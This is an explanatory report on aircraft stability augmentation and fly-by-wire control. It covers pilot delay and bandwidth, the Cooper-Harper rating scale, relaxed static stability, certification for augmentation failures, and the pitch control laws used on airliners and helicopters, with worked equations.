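# Stability Augmentation, Fly-by-Wire and Final Authority: Fitting Fast Machines to Human Control

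## What limits a pilot, and what can a flight computer change?

In a light aircraft, the pilot's stick pulls cables that move hinged panels on the wings and tail, called control surfaces. Elevators pitch the nose up and down, ailerons roll the wings, and the rudder swings the nose left and right, a motion called yaw. In modern fighters and many airliners, the stick instead sends an electrical signal to a computer that moves the surfaces, a system called fly-by-wire. It grew out of stability augmentation, an older technique in which motion sensors trigger small automatic surface movements that steady the aircraft while the pilot flies it.

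Designers adopted stability augmentation and fly-by-wire because some aircraft are too unstable or too quick for a person to steady by hand. A computer between the pilot and the control surfaces can steady these aircraft, but it can also hold them inside limits that the pilot wants to exceed. Someone therefore has to decide in advance who has final authority when pilot and computer disagree. The limits of human control and the question of final authority both arise wherever people supervise automation that acts faster than they do, including AI systems.

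### The loop of pilot and aircraft

Suppose a pilot wants the nose five degrees above the horizon and the instrument shows three. The two-degree difference is the error. The pilot pulls the stick, the elevators tilt, the airflow pushes the tail down, and the nose rises. The pilot then compares the new angle on the instrument with five degrees and corrects again. This is a feedback loop, because the result of each correction affects the next one.

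McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, treated the pilot as one component of this loop, with a measurable input and output. In their first records, the subject watched a screen that showed only the error and worked a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger, while an analog computer stood in for the aircraft. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, drew the same loop as it is in a real cockpit, where the displays, the weather, radio and navigation work, and the pilot's own stress also affect it.

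A flight computer adds a second control loop inside the pilot's. In this inner loop, sensors measure the aircraft's motion and the computer corrects it many times a second. The pilot closes the slower outer loop by watching the result and deciding where to go.

### Stable and unstable motion

An aircraft is stable if it returns to its old attitude by itself after a gust, and unstable if the disturbance keeps growing. Stability in pitch depends largely on where the centre of gravity is. A gust that raises the nose also adds lift. If the centre of gravity is ahead of the centre of lift, the extra lift acts behind the balance point and pushes the nose back down, but if the centre of gravity is behind, the extra lift pushes the nose further up.

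Designers choose the second arrangement because it reduces weight and drag. Tomayko (2000), in *Computers Take Flight*, a history of NASA's digital fly-by-wire programme, explains that the tail of a stable aircraft has to push downward, against the wing's lift. The tail of an unstable aircraft can help to lift, so both tail and wing can be smaller. Boeing once estimated in a paper study that redesigning its KC-135 tanker with relaxed stability would cut the airframe's weight by 25 percent for the same payload.

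The simplest unstable motion grows exponentially. If the error starts at x₀, then after t seconds it is

x(t) = x₀ · e^(pt)

The number p is the pole, a property of the aircraft at a given speed and loading. The error dies away if p is negative and grows if p is positive, doubling in a time T2 = 0.693/p. With an unstable pole of 2 radians per second, any error doubles in about a third of a second.

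### Delay and bandwidth

A pilot's correction always responds to an error that is slightly out of date. This delay hardly matters when the aircraft drifts slowly, but during a fast swing the error may have reversed by the time the correction takes effect, and the correction then makes it worse. Every controller, human or machine, therefore has a bandwidth, the highest frequency at which it can usefully correct errors.

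Delay limits bandwidth by an amount that can be calculated. McRuer and Krendel found that skilled pilots adapt to very different aircraft so that pilot and aircraft together behave roughly the same way. The error shrinks at a rate of ω times its value τ seconds earlier, where τ is the delay and ω, the crossover frequency, measures how hard the pilot corrects. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a high gain fixes errors quickly, but past a certain point the lag turns corrections into disturbances. In this model, that point comes when ωτ reaches π/2, about 1.57. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, ω cannot exceed about 5.2 radians per second, and a sensible pilot stays well below that.

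McRuer and Krendel report a crossover frequency of about 4.75 radians per second and a delay of 0.18 seconds when a given stick position produced a steady rate of rotation. When the stick commanded an acceleration, so that the rotation kept speeding up until the subject reversed it, the crossover frequency fell to 3.25 radians per second and the delay rose to 0.33 seconds. So a pilot has a delay of a few tenths of a second and can usefully correct errors that oscillate at up to a few radians per second, or about one full swing every one to two seconds. These figures come from well-trained, highly motivated people who gave the task their full attention, and a tired pilot who is also talking on the radio will do worse.

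### How far an error grows before the correction lands

An error that doubles every T2 seconds grows, over a delay, by the factor

growth = 2^(delay/T2)

Most of what follows about unstable aircraft depends on this expression. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, if the aircraft doubles an error every 2 seconds, a one-degree error grows to about 1.1 degrees by the time the correction arrives, and the pilot may not notice the difference. If the error doubles every 0.116 seconds, roughly the case for the X-29 research aircraft, it grows to about six degrees.

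The growth is a problem in itself, and it also leaves the pilot less room for misjudgement. In a simplified case, a pilot sees an error, makes a single correction, and waits for it to take effect. The correction helps only if the remaining error is smaller than the one the pilot first saw.

| Time to double | Unstable pole | Growth in 0.3 s | Correction that helps, as a multiple of the error first seen |
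|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.35 rad/s | 1.1 times | between 0.1 and 2.1 |
| 0.35 s | 2 rad/s | 1.8 times | between 0.8 and 2.8 |
| 0.116 s | 6 rad/s | 6 times | between 5 and 7 |

Almost any push in the right direction helps in the slowest aircraft, but the pilot of the fastest must predict a sixfold growth to within about 17 percent, several times a second, for the whole flight.

Real pilots do better than this simplified model. They correct continuously, they see how fast the error is changing as well as its size, and their delay varies. One instructor pilot's delay, which McRuer and Krendel estimated by eye from the traces, fell from 0.14 to 0.07 seconds when the simulated aircraft changed from a steady one to an unstable one with a pole of 2 radians per second. Even with a delay of 0.07 seconds, an error that doubles in 0.116 seconds grows by half before the pilot responds. Jex, McDonnell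 and Phatak (1966) developed a laboratory test of this limit in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*. They raised the instability of a simulated system until the operator lost control, and found that the breaking point depended mainly on the operator's delay.

A computer can respond faster than a pilot. If the sensor, computer and control surface together take 0.03 seconds to respond, the error that grew sixfold before the pilot could respond now grows by a factor of 1.2, close to what the pilot faced in the slow aircraft. The airframe is as unstable as before, but the controller is quick enough to stabilize it.

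### The Cooper-Harper scale

Engineers also need to know how hard the pilot is working, and tracking accuracy is a poor guide to that. Cooper and Harper note that a pilot told to perform well can achieve much the same precision in a wide range of aircraft, good and bad. The bad ones leave the pilot less attention for other duties and for planning ahead.

Their remedy was a scale on which test pilots rate an aircraft from 1 to 10 for a specified task. The pilot first answers up to three yes-or-no questions. Is the aircraft controllable? Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? The first "no" determines the category.

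| Rating | Where the questions lead | What it is like to fly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Yes to all three | Desired performance with minimal extra effort, or none |
| 4 to 6 | No to the third | Adequate performance, but the pilot works to make up for deficiencies |
| 7 to 9 | No to the second | Adequate performance is out of reach; at 9 the pilot needs intense effort just to keep control |
| 10 | No to the first | The pilot will lose control during some part of the task |

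The scale's key term is pilot compensation, the extra effort and attention a pilot uses to make up for an aircraft's faults. A short time to double, as in the calculation above, is one such fault, and the pilot can compensate for it only until no effort or attention is left.

Cooper and Harper accepted that their rating scale is ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 3, but nobody has shown that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 6 to 7, so averages of ratings need caution. Each rating also applies to a specific task, so an aircraft rated 2 in cruise may be rated 7 on a gusty approach. An earlier scale by Cooper included loss of the stability augmenter in its definitions, which confused people. The 1969 version instead has the pilot rate the aircraft separately with the system working and with it failed. For an aircraft that depends on its computer, those two ratings can differ greatly.

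### From the bare airframe to envelope protection

The computer's role can be divided into levels. The lowest is the bare airframe, the aircraft as it would respond with no computer feedback. The next is stability augmentation, which adds automatic corrections to whatever the pilot does, typically by sensing an unwanted rotation and moving a control surface to oppose it.

Control augmentation goes further by making the stick command a motion of the aircraft, such as a pitch rate of five degrees per second. The system then moves the control surfaces as far as needed to produce that motion. The control law is the rule that turns stick and sensor signals into surface movements.

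Fly-by-wire replaces the mechanical link with an electrical one. The term refers only to how the signal travels, so a fly-by-wire system need not stabilize the craft. The hand controller in NASA's Mercury capsule, for example, sent on-off commands to small jets. But once every command passes through a computer, engineers can write nearly any control law they like. They can use this to provide envelope protection, the top rung, which keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, bank, load and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which stalls the wing if it grows too large).

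Even the lower levels of augmentation affect how quickly the pilot responds. McRuer and Krendel list attitude control of a spacecraft with its damper switched off as a case where the stick commands acceleration. With a damper, or with control augmentation that commands a rate, the stick commands a steady rotation instead. In their measurements, the same person's delay was 0.33 seconds under acceleration control and 0.18 seconds under rate control. Acceleration control takes longer because the pilot has to anticipate where the motion is heading, a task that a damper takes over.

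### A short history

The Wright brothers flew a badly unstable aircraft more or less on purpose. Tomayko writes that they began with stable gliders, then gave up stability step by step and relied on the pilot to supply it. The 1903 Flyer was least stable in pitch, and its longest flight lasted 59 seconds. As their flights grew longer, the brothers changed how the aircraft handled. Harper and Cooper, in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, describe this process as keeping a balance between the aircraft's stability and the pilot.

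Longer journeys soon made stability attractive again. A pilot on a night flight wants to be able to let go of the controls for a few seconds, and a stable aircraft is easier to fit with an autopilot. From the 1920s, designers built steadier aircraft with larger tails. This approach worked less well for jets after the Second World War, because they flew both slowly and near the speed of sound, behaved differently at each end of that range, and left pilots too little time to react at high speed. Boeing's B-47 bomber needed dampers to stay steady. A familiar example is the yaw damper, which moves the rudder to counter unwanted swings of the nose. In Canada, Avro found that its CF-105 Arrow interceptor would need a much larger fin to be stable in yaw, and fitted an analog fly-by-wire system instead. The Arrow flew in March 1958, and the government cancelled it the next year.

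Digital flight control came to aircraft on 25 May 1972, when NASA test pilot Gary Krier took off from Edwards Air Force Base in a modified F-8 fighter. Its main flight computer was an Apollo Guidance Computer, the type that had flown on the lunar lander. The F-8 had a three-channel analog backup system but no mechanical one. Krier had spent over 200 hours in a ground simulator. He used the runway with miles of empty lakebed beyond its end because nobody wanted to try the backup for the first time close to the ground.

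The flight showed that software could carry a pilot's commands safely. It did not prove that a computer could control an unstable aircraft, because the F-8 was a conventional aircraft, built in 1958. Tomayko credits the team with being the first in flight control to struggle with software. The programme later flew a prototype of the side-mounted stick planned for the F-16. General Dynamics designed that fighter with relaxed stability in pitch, and its early versions used analog computers. According to Tomayko, within ten years of Krier's flight, designers of new military aircraft were using only digital controls.

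Airliners followed, with digital fly-by-wire entering service on the Airbus A320 in 1988 and on the Boeing 777 in the mid-1990s. Pilots cannot exceed Airbus's limits while the protection is active, but they can override Boeing's, and they still argue about this difference.

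## How does stability augmentation change the aircraft a pilot feels?

A pilot judges an aircraft by how it responds to the stick and how it behaves when left alone. Both depend on a few physical relationships, such as how strongly the nose swings when the angle of attack changes. A computer that moves the elevator in proportion to the aircraft's motion alters those relationships, so the pilot in effect flies a different aircraft. *Flying Qualities of Relaxed Static Stability Aircraft* (Hoh and Mitchell, 1982), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the aim as a system that is "essentially transparent to the pilot", who should find the aircraft pleasant to fly without noticing the system.

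### A worked example in pitch

Two quantities describe the fast part of an aircraft's pitching motion: the angle of attack a, in degrees from its steady value, and the pitch rate q, in degrees per second. The elevator angle d is positive when the trailing edge goes down, which lifts the tail and pushes the nose down. For an invented unstable aircraft, the rates of change of a and q are

a′ = −a + q

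q′ = 6a − q − 10d

In the equation for a′, the +q term means that a rising nose increases the angle of attack, and the −a term means that the extra lift curves the flight path upward, which reduces the angle again. In the equation for q′, −q is the tail's natural resistance to being swung through the air, and −10d is the effect of the elevator. The 6a term makes the aircraft unstable. In a stable aircraft, the coefficient of a would be negative.

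Suppose the elevator stays still and both quantities grow as e^(st). The equation for a′ then gives q = (s + 1)a, and the equation for q′ gives (s + 1)q = 6a. Together they require

(s + 1)² = 6

so s is either +1.45 or −3.45. The motion with the negative root dies out. The positive root is an unstable pole, and it doubles any error in 0.693/1.45, or about 0.48 seconds. A gust that raises the angle of attack by one degree leaves an error of 2.1 degrees after one second and 9 degrees after two.

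Now let sensors measure a and q, and let the computer set the elevator to d = 1.4a + 0.3q. The equation for q′ becomes

q′ = 6a − q − 14a − 3q = −8a − 4q

and the same steps as before lead to

s² + 5s + 12 = 0

Engineers interpret such an equation by matching it to s² + 2ζωs + ω² = 0. The natural frequency ω measures how briskly the aircraft returns to its steady state, and the damping ratio ζ measures how quickly the oscillation dies out. At a damping ratio of zero the aircraft would oscillate forever, and at one or more it returns without overshooting. In the example, ω is about 3.5 radians per second and ζ is 0.72, though the wing, tail and centre of gravity are unchanged. After the same one-degree gust, the error is 0.27 degrees at half a second and less than 0.03 degrees at one second.

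### A missing tail and a missing damper

The gain of 1.4 on angle of attack turns the +6 into −8. A larger tail or a centre of gravity further forward could have had the same effect, so this gain substitutes for a missing tail. The gain of 0.3 on pitch rate turns the −1 into −4. It opposes rotation in either direction, as a door closer slows a door, so it substitutes for a missing damper. The aircraft needs both gains, as switching them on separately shows.

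| Feedback to the elevator | Equation | Resulting motion |
|---|---|---|
| None | s² + 2s − 5 = 0 | Errors double in 0.48 s |
| Pitch rate only (0.3q) | s² + 5s − 2 = 0 | Errors double in 1.9 s |
| Angle of attack only (1.4a) | s² + 2s + 9 = 0 | Stable at 3 rad/s, damping ratio 0.33 |
| Both | s² + 5s + 12 = 0 | Stable at 3.5 rad/s, damping ratio 0.72 |

If augmentation supplies only the restoring effect of the missing tail, the aircraft returns to its steady angle but swings back and forth on the way, taking about one full swing to shrink an error to a tenth of its size. If it supplies only the missing damping, the aircraft still diverges, though four times more slowly than without augmentation.

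A stronger damper, with a pitch-rate gain above 0.5, would stabilize this model by itself. Hoh and Mitchell write that pitch-rate feedback can never fully stabilize an aircraft of this kind, however high the gain. The claims differ because the two-equation model holds airspeed constant. In a real aircraft the speed also drifts, and a rate gyro, which measures rotation, reads zero once the nose stops moving, even at the wrong attitude. A slow divergence therefore remains. Hoh and Mitchell add that with a strong damper it would be so slow that the pilot probably could not tell it from turbulence.

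Designers have often relied on pitch rate anyway, because angle of attack is hard to measure well. The usual sensor is a small vane in the airstream, and a gust turns the vane just as a change in the aircraft's attitude does. Hoh and Mitchell mention a fighter that fed angle of attack to its elevator during the landing approach. Its pilots complained of uncontrolled pitching in rough air. An angle-of-attack system also needs a reference angle to steer towards, which changes with weight, loading and flight condition, whereas the reference for pitch rate in straight flight is zero. Designers can also feed back the nose's angle to the horizon, which stabilizes the aircraft relative to the horizon instead of the oncoming air.

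### What happens at the stick

Suppose the pilot of the example aircraft wants to hold a steady pull-up, with one extra degree of angle of attack and a pitch rate of one degree per second. For the bare airframe, setting q′ to zero gives 6 − 1 − 10d = 0, so d is +0.5. The trailing edge must therefore be down, which requires a push on the stick. The pilot must pull to start the nose rising, then push continuously to keep the pitch rate from growing.

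With the feedback on, the computer contributes 1.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 degrees of nose-down elevator, and the pilot holds 1.2 degrees of pull against it throughout the manoeuvre. The elevator sits at +0.5 degrees, just as it does with the feedback off, but the aircraft now feels stable. The pilot pulls to raise the nose and holds the pull to keep it there, and the nose returns when the pilot lets go.

The stick and the elevator can be in different positions like this because the computer usually acts through a series servo, which moves the surface without moving the stick. Hoh and Mitchell compare it to a control rod that changes length. A parallel servo, which most autopilots of the time used, moves the stick and surface together. Flight tests showed that pilots could hardly fly by hand when the stick kept moving by itself.

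Lockheed applied the idea fully in a NASA-sponsored simulator study of its L-1011 airliner. The simulated system fed back pitch rate, vertical acceleration and airspeed, and engineers tuned it to make the aircraft respond the same way wherever its centre of gravity lay. Hoh and Mitchell report that, in early results, pilots gave steady ratings of 3 or better on the Cooper-Harper scale, even with loadings that made the bare airframe unstable.

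### The yaw damper and its washout filter

Airliners used feedback on the rudder long before they used it on the elevator. When a swept-wing jet's nose swings to the right, its left wing meets the air more squarely, gains lift and rolls the aircraft to the right. The nose then swings back and the same thing happens on the other side. Pilots call this coupled swinging and rocking Dutch roll. The B-47 needed a yaw damper because of it, according to Plane & Pilot's *This Incredible Plane*.

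The damper opposes any yaw rate it senses. This works well in straight flight, but in a steady turn the nose has to keep yawing at a constant rate, and a plain damper would hold the rudder against the turn. It can also change how the aircraft banks. Pilots expect an airliner to stay in a bank, or very nearly, when they centre the controls after moving the ailerons. In MathWorks' worked example *Yaw Damper Design for a 747 Jet Aircraft*, plain yaw-rate feedback removes this slow behaviour from the simulated 747 along with the fast oscillation.

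A washout filter separates the two by speed. It passes quick changes in yaw rate and gradually discards a steady value. MathWorks uses the form

H(s) = s / (s + 0.2)

which has a time constant of five seconds. If the aircraft suddenly begins to yaw at a constant rate, the filter passes the whole signal at first, 37 percent of it after five seconds and 5 percent after fifteen. The damper therefore resists the start of a turn and then leaves the turn alone. An oscillation at one radian per second, or one swing every six seconds, passes at 98 percent of its strength, so the damper still works on motions of that speed.

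In the 747 example, the best damping ratio this filter can achieve is only about 0.3, and raising the gain further reduces it. *Flight Control Systems Properties and Problems* (McRuer and Johnston, 1975) gives the general reason. As the gain rises, the oscillation at first becomes better damped, then moves towards a different motion that is fixed by the airframe and may itself be poorly damped. At very high gain, the rudder holds the yaw rate close to zero. The remaining rolling and sideslipping hardly register on a yaw-rate gyro, so the damper cannot remove them.

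### Why early systems had so little authority

Sutherland's *Fly-by-Wire Flight Control Systems* (1968), a paper from the US Air Force's flight dynamics laboratory, describes early stability augmentation as having "very limited authority". Engineers added it to an ordinary mechanical control system and let it move the control surface only a short way. In a typical pitch arrangement given by Hoh and Mitchell, the pilot's mechanical path commands the elevator's full travel, 15 degrees one way and 10 the other, while the augmentation can add or subtract no more than 4 degrees.

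The limit is there in case of a hardover, a fault that drives the servo to the end of its travel and leaves it there. If that travel is limited to 4 degrees, the pilot can cancel the fault by moving the stick the opposite way and still have elevator to spare.

How much time the pilot has to respond to a hardover depends on the bare airframe, so limiting the servo's travel makes the failure survivable only if the aircraft can fly without the servo. If an aircraft's tail alone gives it the well-behaved motion of the worked example, a 4-degree hardover changes its angle of attack by about 3 degrees, and it settles there. The example's unstable airframe, with its feedback gone and the same 4 degrees of elevator stuck on, is 16 degrees off after one second and still diverging.

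Limiting the augmentation to a small share of surface travel also causes problems in normal operation. At a gain of 1.4, a disturbance of about 2.9 degrees uses up all 4 degrees of travel. On a landing approach at 140 knots, a vertical gust of about 7 knots is enough to do this. Beyond that point, the augmentation can't move the surface any further, and the aircraft responds to any additional disturbance as it would without augmentation. Hoh and Mitchell warn that this could happen in wind shear during the landing flare, the last few seconds in which the pilot raises the nose to soften the touchdown. A later part of this report covers how surface travel limits the instability that any controller can handle.

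Engineers came to depend on these supposedly optional systems well before they intended to. Sutherland notes that some aircraft, in some conditions, already needed their augmentation to survive. He writes that security in modern high-performance aircraft had come to mean a reliable stability augmentation system rather than a mechanical flight control system. McRuer and Johnston collected examples of this dependence. When the yaw damper failed on the B-58 bomber, the roll damper or the autopilot became unstable, and a review board recorded that the aircraft would get a triple-redundant yaw damper. Pilots of the B-70 could not manoeuvre it in roll at high supersonic speed with the augmentation off. The F-111 had a triple yaw damper designed to keep working after a failure.

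### Relaxed static stability

Relaxed static stability means deliberately giving up some or all of an aircraft's natural stability in pitch. Designers measure it by the static margin, the distance from the centre of gravity back to the neutral point, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. The neutral point is the centre-of-gravity position at which a disturbed aircraft neither returns nor diverges. Handling suffers well before the centre of gravity reaches the neutral point. As the centre of gravity moves back, the nose responds more sluggishly and keeps drifting after the pilot releases the stick. Hoh and Mitchell quote a typical comment from pilots of such aircraft, "It wallows in turbulence."

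The main benefit of relaxed stability is lower drag. Moving the centre of gravity back reduces the tail's downward push, so the wing can fly at a smaller angle and there is less trim drag, the drag that comes from keeping the aircraft balanced. A smaller tail also creates less friction because it has less surface. In NASA's Energy Efficient Transport programme, Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed all proposed heavily augmented airliners, and Hoh and Mitchell cite relaxed stability as one of the programme's most important sources of fuel savings. When they wrote, Lockheed was flying an L-1011 at a static margin of one percent.

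For fighters the attraction is agility, because a stable aircraft resists any change in its angle of attack, including those its pilot wants. To hold one extra degree of angle of attack in the pull-up described above, the naturally stable aircraft needs 1.2 degrees of elevator with the trailing edge up, which pushes the tail down and reduces lift. The unstable aircraft needs half a degree with the trailing edge down, which adds lift. Sutherland had already argued in 1968 that once an aircraft's safety depended on its electronics anyway, designers could ignore the stability of the airframe and build aircraft that were lighter, more manoeuvrable and lower in drag.

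An airliner with a small but positive static margin can still manage with a limited-authority damper. Once the margin is negative, the feedback has to act in every gust and manoeuvre, so designers give it the full travel of the surface, as they did on the F-16 and the Space Shuttle. A hardover with full travel would be catastrophic, and so would a failure that merely left the surface centred, because either would leave the pilot with an aircraft that no person can steady. The system therefore has to keep working through its own faults, unlike the older dampers, which pilots could switch off.

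### How engineers judge an augmented aircraft

Some of the criteria set ranges for quantities in the worked example. Hoh and Mitchell list guidance values from a military standard then in draft. The damping ratio of the fast pitching motion should lie between 0.30 and 1.5. Its natural frequency should exceed a minimum that depends on how quickly the flight path follows the nose. In the example that rate is 1 per second, which would make the minimum 1 radian per second for landing and 0.8 for cruise. The augmented aircraft passes easily, with a frequency of 3.5 and a damping ratio of 0.72. The version with only angle-of-attack feedback would barely meet the damping minimum, at 0.33.

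These ranges describe an aircraft that responds like a simple, conventional one. The response of a heavily augmented aircraft also depends on filters that smooth the stick signal, filters that keep the system from exciting vibrations in the structure, and the computer's processing time. Engineers therefore look for the simple aircraft whose response is closest to the real one, and represent the mismatch as a single pure delay between stick and response, called the equivalent time delay.

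Small delays in the controls greatly affect handling. In flight experiments, handling ratings worsened by about one Cooper-Harper point for every 0.05 seconds of delay. (Cooper and Harper treated their scale as ordinal, but Hoh and Mitchell cite a later experiment in which pilots read its phrases as evenly spaced between 1 and 6.) McRuer and Krendel's crossover model offers a possible explanation. For a pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds, another 0.1 seconds in the controls cuts the theoretical limit on crossover frequency from 5.2 to 3.9 radians per second.

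Ordinary test flying can miss the problem. Hoh and Mitchell compare two landing experiments, both in aircraft whose response the researchers could alter in flight. In one, pilots could touch down anywhere on the runway, and added delay lowered their ratings only modestly. In the other, they had to make an aggressive sidestep and then land on a particular spot, and the ratings fell much faster as delay increased. Test engineers speak of flying-quality cliffs, where an aircraft that is pleasant to fly gently becomes very hard to control in a demanding task. The Space Shuttle handled well when its pilots moved the stick gradually, but two astronauts who made rapid corrections near touchdown set off large oscillations. Hoh and Mitchell therefore wanted certification flights to include aggressive tracking, moderate turbulence, precision landings in wind shear and periods when the pilot is attending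 to something else.

### When the augmentation fails

The certification rules of the time described only the minimum needed for safe flight. Hoh and Mitchell conclude that an aircraft must still meet that minimum after its augmentation fails, because anything worse is by definition unsafe. They suggest that, for an augmented aircraft, the rules may be more relevant to the failed state than to the normal one.

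FAA guidance classified flight control functions by the effect of losing them. A function was essential if its loss would make the aircraft or crew less able to cope with adverse conditions, and it had to fail less than once in 100,000 flight hours. If the loss would prevent continued safe flight and landing, the function was critical and the limit was about once in a billion hours. Augmentation that noticeably affects handling is at least essential. It becomes critical when the airframe is too unstable to fly without it, so regulators need to know how much instability a pilot can manage.

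Hoh and Mitchell take a time to double of 6 seconds from the military data and label it acceptable but not desirable. They add that the measure may not separate good aircraft from bad ones sharply enough, and ask for more research. Even as a rough guide, the 6-second value clearly rules out the worked example, in which errors double every 0.48 seconds. If the pilot looks away for five seconds, an error that doubles every 6 seconds grows by a factor of 1.8, while the error in the worked example would grow more than a thousandfold if the aircraft stayed intact.

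Their more general proposal is a pilot rating of 5 or better, again for the whole aircraft and its task. A rating of 5 means the pilot can get adequate performance with considerable effort, while a 6 requires extensive effort, which they think exceeds what the rules mean by "without exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength". FAA certification pilots had set the same boundary in an earlier simulation of short-takeoff aircraft. The boundary rests on an interpretation of the rules' wording, and because ratings depend on the task, it means little without the demanding test flights.

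Hoh and Mitchell considered a failure rate of one in a billion hours out of reach for the flight control systems of 1982. Mechanical controls had not come close either. Sutherland estimated from US airline records of 1952 to 1959 that their chance of failure on a one-hour flight was 2.3 in ten million. He calculated that an electrical system with four parallel channels, any two of which were enough to fly on, could match this if each channel failed at most 2.7 times in a thousand hours. The arithmetic works for three axes of control, since the chance that at least three of the four channels fail in some axis is about 3 × 4 × 0.0027³, or 2.4 in ten million.

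The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, but four identical computers with the same programming mistake can all fail in the same second, and adding a fifth would not help. Hoh and Mitchell favour a backup that shares nothing with the main system and is simple enough to be very reliable, even if the aircraft flies less well on it. Boeing had proposed one for its supersonic transport. The main system would have had four digital channels, and the analog backup, which Boeing called a hardened stability augmentation system, would have run simplified control laws. The rating of 5 or better would apply to the aircraft on this backup. Opponents of fly-by-wire airliners replied that a simultaneous failure of all four main channels, however unlikely, was still an unacceptable risk, and Hoh and Mitchell agreed that manufacturers would have to demonstrate such a backup before anyone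 considered certifying the aircraft. They also wanted tests of the failure itself at the worst point in the flight, because the pilot has to get through the jolt of the changeover before the backup's quality matters.

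## What does the stick command in a fly-by-wire aircraft?

Under control augmentation, the stick sets a target and the computer moves the control surfaces to meet it. Engineers can choose almost any quantity as the target, so pilots may have to fly two aircraft with identical wings and engines quite differently.

### Counting the inputs in a ten-metre move

A hovering helicopter moves sideways by tilting, which points part of its rotor's lift to one side. A tilt of 6 degrees accelerates it at about one metre per second squared. Four integrations separate the pilot's hand from the helicopter's position. Angular acceleration builds up a rate of rotation, rotation builds up tilt, tilt builds up sideways speed, and speed builds up distance.

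Suppose a helicopter pilot wants to move ten metres to the right and stop, there is no wind or drag, and the helicopter responds instantly. If the stick commands velocity, the pilot moves it to command two metres per second, holds it there for five seconds, and centres it. If the stick commands attitude, the pilot holds 6 degrees of right tilt for about 3.1 seconds to gain speed, then 6 degrees of left tilt for another 3.1 seconds to stop.

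If the stick commands a rate of rotation, the pilot has to produce those tilts by hand, rolling right to 6 degrees, later left through level to 6 degrees left, and finally right to level. If the stick commands angular acceleration, each of those three rotations needs one push to start it and an opposite push to stop it.

| Stick commands | With the stick centred, the helicopter keeps | Inputs for the move | How a leftover error in that quantity moves the helicopter off position |
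|---|---|---|---|
| Angular acceleration | its rate of rotation | 6 (4 if the pilot runs the rotations together) | with the cube of time |
| Rate of rotation | its tilt | 3 | with the square of time |
| Attitude | its speed | 2 | in proportion to time |
| Velocity | its position | 1 | not at all |

Under acceleration command, a pilot who stops a rotation imperfectly and leaves a rate of half a degree per second will be 1.8 metres off position after five seconds and 14 metres off after ten. Under rate command the computer stops the rotation, so the comparable error is a tilt of half a degree, which moves the aircraft 1.1 metres in five seconds and 4.3 in ten. With each step down the table, the computer takes over one more integration, which leaves the pilot with fewer corrections and more time to make them. This is consistent with McRuer and Krendel's finding that pilots respond sooner under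 rate command than under acceleration command.

More help from the computer also has drawbacks. A computer that controls velocity also sets how steeply the aircraft tilts, so the pilot gives up some freedom to manoeuvre hard. In an aeroplane, an attitude command has another drawback. The right attitude changes with speed and flap setting, so the pilot has to keep holding or trimming the stick to a new position. Gautrey (1997), in *Generic regional aircraft flying qualities for the approach and landing task*, a simulator study from Cranfield University in England, therefore left attitude and flight-path-angle commands out of his comparison of airliner control laws. In earlier Cranfield work by Field, pilots on the approach had rated angle commands below the corresponding rate commands.

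### Helicopters in poor visibility

ADS-33, the US Army's handling standard for military helicopters, bases the type of command on what the pilot can see. Test pilots fly precise manoeuvres near the ground and rate, from 1 to 5, how well they can judge the helicopter's attitude and its horizontal and vertical speed. Those ratings place the visual conditions in one of three grades. In the best grade, rate command can be enough for good handling. In the middle grade, the standard calls for attitude command with attitude hold, and in the worst it calls for velocity command with position hold.

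The ten-metre move suggests why. With a rate command, the pilot has to see the tilt and sideways drift to correct them. In blowing dust or through night-vision goggles, even a skilled pilot may be unable to see a drift of a few tenths of a metre per second, but a computer with motion sensors can still detect and correct it.

Older helicopters with mechanical controls need extra hardware to use such control laws. Kaczenski (2026), a Navy news story with the placeholder title *test news story spacing reported by navy*, describes the first flight test, on 27 February 2026, of an add-on for the H-60 helicopter family. The system helps pilots land in dust, fog or snow, or on a pitching deck. The story gives no measurements of the improvement.

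### Pitch rate, C*, load factor and C*U

Airliner designers have argued mostly about pitch, where they have four main laws to choose from. The simplest is pitch-rate command with attitude hold. The computer subtracts the measured pitch rate from the one the pilot commands to get an error e, then sets the elevator by

elevator command = K₁ · e + K₂ · ∫ e dt

The K₁ term responds to the present error. The K₂ term adds up past errors, so the elevator keeps moving until the error reaches zero and then holds its position. In the last section's steady pull-up, the pilot of the unstable bare airframe had to push to hold half a degree of elevator. Under this law, the pilot holds the stick where it commands one degree per second, and the K₂ term supplies the half degree. When the pilot centres the stick, the commanded rate is zero and the nose stays where it is.

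The integral also trims the aircraft. In a conventional aircraft, the pilot trims by turning a wheel or pressing a switch until the stick needs no force, and has to do it again whenever the speed changes. With pitch-rate command the pilot has nothing to trim, which suits a small sidestick, but can no longer tell from the stick force whether the aircraft is fast or slow.

C* (pronounced "C-star") blends two quantities:

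C* = n + K · q

Here n is the load factor, the lift divided by the weight, measured in g, and q is the pitch rate. The blend matches what a pilot notices, which is mostly the nose moving at low speed and mostly the extra g at high speed. Gautrey used the classical value of K, 12.4 g per radian per second. In a steady pull-up the change in load factor is Vq/g, where V is the airspeed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the two terms are equal at about 236 knots. At an approach speed of 120 knots, the pitch-rate term makes up two-thirds of the total, so C* feels much like a pitch-rate law.

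Gautrey considers the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 closer to a pure load-factor demand than to C*, which writers often say they use. With a load-factor demand, the stick commands g and a centred stick keeps the flight path straight. An extra 0.1 g curves the path upward by about 0.9 degrees per second at 120 knots, and by about a quarter of that at 470 knots. Load-factor feedback does not damp the fast pitching motion, so designers must also add some pitch-rate feedback. Automatic trim moves the tailplane to take over any steady load from the elevator.

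Boeing's law for the 777, C*U, adds airspeed, written U, to C*. The trim switch sets a reference speed, and the computer treats any difference from it as a force on the stick. If the aircraft is slow, the nose tends to drop unless the pilot pulls. Gautrey found about one pound of force for every 3.2 knots suitable on the approach, so a pilot who is ten knots slow has to hold a pull of about three pounds. Under US certification rules, a conventional airliner should give at least one pound for every six knots. Gautrey describes the 777's law inconsistently, in one place as based on C* and in another as load factor with speed feedback, but both versions restore the link between speed and stick force.

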